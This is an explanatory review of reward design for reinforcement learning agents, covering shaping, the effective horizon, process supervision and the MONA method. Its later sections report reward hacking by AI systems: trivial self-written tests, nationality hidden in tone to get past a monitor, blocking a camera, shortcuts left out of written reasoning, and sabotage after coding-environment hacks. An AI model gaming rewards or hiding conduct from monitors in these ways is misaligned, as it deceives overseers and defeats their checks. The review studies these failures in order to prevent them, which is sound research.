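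SAC did worse with ordinary shaping, using the same h, than with no shaping. Cheng and colleagues give two reasons. Shaping changes the scale of the rewards, to which SAC is sensitive, and it doesn't make the learner use the shorter horizon that h allows. On a hopping robot, raising λ above 0.98 reduced performance, which supports the second reason. Cheng and colleagues also tuned HuRL's extra settings for each task, so part of its lead may come from that tuning.

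### Using a guess to decide where to explore

*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) uses a guess at the optimal value without changing the objective. It assumes that the true optimal value is at most β times the guess. The learner caps its value estimates at this limit and gives smaller exploration bonuses where the guess is low.

Suppose an agent has 20 steps and earns 1 for every step it spends at a goal 10 steps away. The best policy earns 10, but after one step in the wrong direction the agent can earn at most 8. If the guess is exact and β = 1.2, the limit after the wrong move is 9.6, which is less than 10, so the learner can eventually rule out that direction and every state that can be reached only that way. With β = 1.5 the limit is 12, so the learner has to explore further.

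The main term in their bound on total shortfall is proportional to

H × β × (largest guess) × √(S′ × A × T)

where S′ is the number of states that the guess doesn't rule out, A is the number of actions and T is the number of episodes. In the comparable bound without a guess, H² replaces the first three factors and S′ includes every state.

For an outcome reward of at most 1, guessing 1 in every state is enough to replace H² with H. This guess contains no information about which states are good, so the improvement comes only from knowing the scale of the reward. Reducing S′ requires an informative guess.

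In simulated mazes, the guess at V∗ helped most when the agent started in the middle and half the maze was irrelevant. It helped less in a single corridor, where all exploration led towards the goal. Gupta and colleagues made the guesses by randomly rescaling the true V∗, so the tests don't show how easily a designer could get a good one.

### How far ahead a learner needs to search

A designer would like to know in advance whether a task needs this kind of help. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, propose a measure based on a very simple planner. At each step, the planner tries every sequence of k actions, completes each one m times with random actions, and chooses the first action of the sequence with the best average return. If there are A possible actions, the effective horizon is the smallest value of

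k + log_A(m)

that finds the best policy at least half the time. The planner's total cost grows exponentially with this number, but only as the square of the task's actual length.

In the H-step task with H = 20 and two actions, a direct calculation gives:

| Objective | Random completions per action | Effective horizon | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of right actions | About 20 | About 5 | About 800 |
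| All or nothing | About 240,000 | About 19 | About 10 million |

Giving the whole additive reward at the end doesn't change the first row, because every completion runs to the end of the task. Laidlaw and colleagues make the same point with a similar example. So a distant reward isn't necessarily hard to plan for. The all-or-nothing objective is hard because random completions almost never succeed.

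Researchers tested the effective horizon by computing every state and transition of 155 deterministic environments, mostly short versions of video games. In 104 of them, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action with the highest value under random play. PPO solved 80 of these 104 within 5 million steps, but only 15 of the other 51. The bound based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount of data PPO needed, compared with 0.69 for the best of the older bounds, which ignores rewards beyond a planning window.

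The measure predicted the effect of shaping less well. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of 33 grid worlds and compared the predicted and actual changes in the data needed. The correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for deep Q-learning. The older planning-window bound did better for deep Q-learning, at 0.70.

With no discounting and a potential of 0 at the end of the episode, shaping shifts all full returns from a given state by the same amount, so it can't change the simple planner's choices or the effective horizon. Any predicted effect must come from the formula used to bound the effective horizon, or from shaping that doesn't meet these conditions.

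Computing the measure also requires a complete table of the environment, and the measure doesn't account for a network applying what it learned in one state to another. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the work to environments with random transitions. The measure is most useful as a rough guide to whether completions from the current policy contain enough information to choose the next action.

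### Choosing a reward for a given planner

If rollouts take little compute and the value estimate is weak, the designer can keep the true reward and run each rollout to the end. Adding a potential then neither helps nor harms, as with other full returns. The number of rollouts needed depends mainly on how often they succeed and how much the next action affects success. If one action leads to success 10% of the time and another 5% of the time, a planner needs about 220 rollouts of each for the difference to equal two standard errors. If both rates are close to 0, the planner needs a better starting policy, an easier version of the task or some information about partial progress.

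If the value estimate is good but the search is short, the designer can use the estimate as a leaf value. This gives the planner the same choices as shaping without changing the scale of every reward. A planner that examines every outcome in an accurate model can then safely search further, while one that samples a few outcomes may do better with a single step, as in the maze. Rewards for particular actions can correct sampling errors that leaf values can't, but the designer will probably have to retune them whenever the planner changes.

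If a learner's computing power will grow, the guidance should either cancel out over a complete task or disappear as the learner improves. Potential-based shaping cancels out. HuRL's guidance disappears if the designer raises λ towards 1 during training, which gradually removes the bias from a poor guess. Raising λ from 0.95 to 1 makes sense only if the learner can handle the full horizon by then, because otherwise the original difficulty returns.

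The designer can also improve the guidance during training, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) does by updating a potential throughout. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) analyzes rewards that change with the learner's current policy. In one simple case, the reward first penalizes the worst action and then, once the learner has stopped taking it, the second worst. Bahrpeyma notes that researchers still don't know how quickly such rewards can change without making learning unstable. Until they do, a sensible precaution is to rerun the agent with more search or a longer horizon before adopting a designed reward, and to measure the true objective each time. One extra step of search would have exposed the problem in the corridor.

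## Which errors a learner can exploit under each kind of supervision

With one extra step of search, the planner in the corridor found a way to collect reward without going through the door. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the agent's designer wouldn't want. Testing the agent with more search exposes a trick only if someone recognises it, and people may miss the tricks of an agent more capable than they are. Some safety researchers therefore propose rewarding each step for making sense to people, which gives the agent less reason to look for routes that people don't understand.

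### The case for supervising steps

*The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought, argues that people can trust a system because it has worked well on similar tasks, or because they understand what each part does. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, although they had no record of very similar missions to rely on.

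The same choice arises when training an AI to advise on business decisions. Outcome supervision reinforces whatever advice preceded high returns, while process supervision reinforces advice that a human supervisor, using AI tools to help study it, judges good before anyone knows the result.

The safety argument for supervising steps is that most outcome measures can't fully distinguish good outcomes from those that only seem good. If compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution is the easiest way to get a high score, a capable enough optimiser will eventually do it. A supervisor who understood such a step beforehand would reject it, so the agent would gain nothing by proposing it. Supervising steps also works for tasks whose outcomes arrive too late to train on, such as forecasts several decades ahead.

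Ought concedes that training a whole system on its final result almost always improves any single measure of performance. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way replaced systems built from separately designed parts. A company that supervises steps will therefore face pressure to tune them for the final result too, and the steps may then stop making sense on their own.

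### When step scores bring the outcome back

The argument assumes that a step's reward reflects a person's understanding of that step. Many step scores, such as those in Math-Shepherd, instead come from having a model finish the task from that step and checking its answers. If each reward is the change in this predicted success rate, and the learner maximises the sum of the rewards, the theorem on advantages implies that the learner is again maximising the outcome.

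Suppose honest solutions pass the final check 80% of the time, while a trick always passes. If the model that completes the solutions uses the trick whenever it is available, a step that sets up the trick raises the predicted success rate from 0.8 to 1, and the learner receives a reward of 0.2 for that step. The step reward therefore encourages cheating sooner than an outcome reward would.

Having humans judge each step doesn't prevent exploitation if the learner still maximises total reward over the task, because an early step can look fine and also make later rewards easier to get. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary reinforcement learning with step rewards teaches an agent to follow a process that looks good and leads to a high final reward, whether or not the process is sound.

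### Who judges the future, and how far ahead training looks

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary learner looks for the action that maximises

r(s, a) + E[ V(s′) ]

where V comes from the rewards that later actions collect. A MONA learner maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or a model, but must score the action without seeing its consequences.

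This approach separates how far ahead training optimizes from how future consequences are judged, which ordinary training combines. Only the immediate reward reinforces each action, and the overseer judges how that action will affect the future. The agent can still learn long plans if the overseer understands why each step is useful.

Apart from discounting, MONA's formula is the same as HuRL's at λ = 0, with approval in place of the designer's guess at future value. HuRL shortens the horizon to speed up learning, while MONA does so for safety, to keep the agent from learning plans whose benefits the overseer can't foresee.

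Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate result of its action and the reward and approval for that action. An ordinary agent also has an incentive to control every later state and reward. The MONA agent can still gain by making the current action look better to the overseer than it is.

The MONA paper also proves that the method finds the best policy if the approval equals the optimal future value. If the approval equals the future value under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert, because the immediate reward plus the approval (r_I + r_A) is then the expert's Q-value, and choosing the action with the highest Q-value in every state can't do worse than following the expert.

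In the first theorem, "best" means best under the reward as written, so if that reward has a loophole, approval that perfectly predicts future reward will lead the agent to it one step at a time. MONA's safety therefore depends on an overseer who judges progress on the real task, and more accurate predictions of a flawed reward can make the agent less safe.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the two language-model settings, each with two steps, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether the second reward could reinforce the first step.

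In the first setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, which almost any code could pass. It earned high measured reward, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward and wrote better code. This pattern held across ten runs of each method.

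In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to approve it, seeing only the rewritten text. By design, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

The ordinary learner rarely triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than is possible without using nationality. It had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally but treating the same finances as a cause for concern when the applicant was English. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, its accuracy fell sharply. The MONA model reached about the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect it.

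In the third setting, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then score with both. With accurate approval, an agent trained with a one-step horizon pushed in a single box, while agents trained with longer horizons learned to block the camera. Noisy approval made the one-step agent less reliable, but even with a lot of noise, an agent trained with some intermediate horizon solved the task without hacking.

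*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives final figures from the published data for a version trained with PPO. The ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never blocked the camera and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

These tasks demonstrate the mechanism well, but they don't show how often it would matter in practice. Each task was designed around a known trick, and in the programming task the model was told to write incorrect solutions at first, to leave room for improvement. MONA also doesn't protect against tricks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer.

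### What MONA costs

A MONA agent will almost always earn less measured reward than an ordinary agent. Its work can still be better if the measure is flawed, as in the programming task, but if the measure is accurate, lower reward means worse work. In a 2016 game of Go, AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably have given that move little approval, so a MONA agent would have had trouble learning it.

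Under Singh and Yee's bound, an agent could lose up to 0.4 out of a total reward of 1 over 20 steps, even if approval is always within 0.01 of the optimal future value. An ordinary learner can correct an overseer's mistakes from the outcomes it observes, but MONA is designed to prevent this.

The designer also has to choose what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately, provided that a single unit can't do unacceptable harm. In early 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and preferred better monitoring. They saw a stronger case for MONA when systems are far more capable than people, or when even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable.

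### Approval learned from outcomes

Asking people to judge every step is expensive, so designers may want to generate the approval automatically. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried having a frozen model make the decision from each summary and using the result as approval for the summary. The hack came back, as the learner conveyed nationality through the summary's tone and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on it.

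| How far ahead training looked | What scored the summary | Did decisions depend on nationality? |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps | The monitor | Yes |
| One step | The monitor | No |
| One step | The decision of a frozen model | Yes |

Shortening the horizon didn't help in the last case because the score for one step already included the outcome. Completion labels like Math-Shepherd's also include the outcome, and Farquhar and colleagues explicitly rule them out as a source of approval. These labels leave less room for exploitation when a program can reliably check the final answer, but they still carry over any mistakes in the check.

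Approval can depend on outcomes to different degrees. The most cautious overseer approves only steps that would help in a plan the overseer could carry out. A less cautious one approves any step whose usefulness is clear. An overseer could also rely on a prediction market, but traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and never mention the reason. If the overseer waits for the real outcome, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues expect safety to fall and measured reward to rise as approval depends more on outcomes, but they left testing this in a realistic setting to future work.

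Heath began to test learned approval in Camera Dropbox, calculating it as the output of a model that predicted intended behavior minus the output of a model that predicted hacking. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is little evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails at the task has few opportunities to hack it. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each configuration once. The method also needs examples that someone has identified as hacking, whereas MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't have to recognise the hack.

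### Which mistakes are worth finding

An outcome check can be accurate on typical answers and still be easy to exploit, because training reinforces any wrong answers it accepts. Suppose that in 1,000 attempts at a hard problem, a model gives 1 correct answer and 10 wrong answers that the check accepts. About 91% of the accepted answers are then wrong. If the model solves an easier problem half the time and the check still accepts 10 wrong answers per 1,000 attempts, only about 2% of the accepted answers are wrong. False positives therefore do the most damage on the hardest problems, where training has few correct answers to reinforce.

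Summing step scores lets a learner exploit a different mistake: a penalty too small to offset what a bad action gains in later steps. Suppose each honest step in a 20-step task scores 0.9. One action, such as editing the log that the scorer reads, scores only 0.5 but makes every later step score 1. Honest work totals 18, while tampering at the first step totals 19.5.

A learner trained one step at a time leaves the log alone because tampering scores 0.5 and the alternative scores 0.9. It would tamper if the scorer mistakenly gave tampering 0.95, so errors about individual actions still matter, and they can add up to as large a loss as in the summed case. The advantage of training this way is that it doesn't reward the learner for accepting a lower score now to reach states where the scorer is easier to fool.

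| What the learner maximises | Mistakes it can exploit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A check of the finished result | Bad results that pass | A long, repetitive response that happens to contain the right answer |
| The sum of step scores | Overrated steps, extra steps, and early steps that make later ones easier to fake | Very simple tests that almost any code passes |
| Each step score separately | Overrated steps | Code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers |

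If each step reward is the exact change in a single value estimate, with the true outcome at the end, the errors in the estimate cancel when the learner sums the rewards. Step rewards used this way therefore belong in the first row.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Designers often combine an outcome reward with a penalty for misconduct that a monitor detects. Baum (2026) analyses this arrangement in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*. Breaking a rule raises an agent's expected reward if the expected gain in outcome reward exceeds the expected penalty. Suppose an agent succeeds 50% of the time when it follows a rule and 90% when it breaks it, and the penalty is as large as the reward for success. Breaking the rule then brings more expected reward unless the monitor catches at least 40% of violations. The agent can respond to the penalty by following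 the rule or by becoming harder to catch, and Baum argues that more training can make it better at evading the monitor.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcut-related words became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

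Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more detail on the run, which was small and not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26% during training. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, and shortcuts that the model mentioned at all fell by only about 10%. The much larger fall in shortcut-related words may mean that the model often mentioned shortcuts more briefly.

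In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention shortcuts less. It doesn't show that the penalty caused more shortcuts, which could have come from the rest of the training.

The incident shows the risk of scoring a visible step instead of the conduct it describes. A line in a proof is part of the proof, so correcting a bad line improves the result. But when a coding model writes that it will tailor its program to the tests, that sentence only describes its plan, and the model can omit it and still tailor the program. Penalising the sentence may leave the conduct unchanged and make it harder to detect, so it is safer to score the code and keep the reasoning as evidence. Google gives a similar reason for its policy of not penalising what models write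 in their reasoning.

But removing the penalty doesn't guarantee honest reasoning. In one loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid the information in its tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

### When the result can be verified

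People who prefer outcome checks argue that a good check is harder to fool than a judge of steps. How persuasive a line sounds has no effect on a program that verifies formal proofs, and the rules of Go determine who won however strange the moves were. Adding a learned step scorer in these cases gives the learner new errors to exploit, which is one reason DeepSeek-R1's developers preferred rule-based checks. Farquhar and colleagues partly agree, since they consider MONA most valuable where outcome evaluations are imperfect.

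Many automatic checks are much weaker than a proof checker. Hubinger (2025) and other researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research taught a language model about possible hacks, then trained it in some of Anthropic's real coding environments, which it learned to exploit. The model then misbehaved more widely, cooperating with malicious actors and attempting sabotage, including in the code for the study itself. A false positive can therefore do more harm than rewarding one bad program.

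Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This finding doesn't show whether the improvement came from better outcome checks, better supervision of steps or something else.

Even a perfectly accurate check can be dangerous if it measures only part of what the designer wants. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending ransomware. The profit is real, so verifying it more carefully wouldn't help. The developers could add a scanner for malicious code and penalise whatever it finds, but ordinary training might then teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would have no incentive to learn this unless the overseer thought compressing the code was useful.
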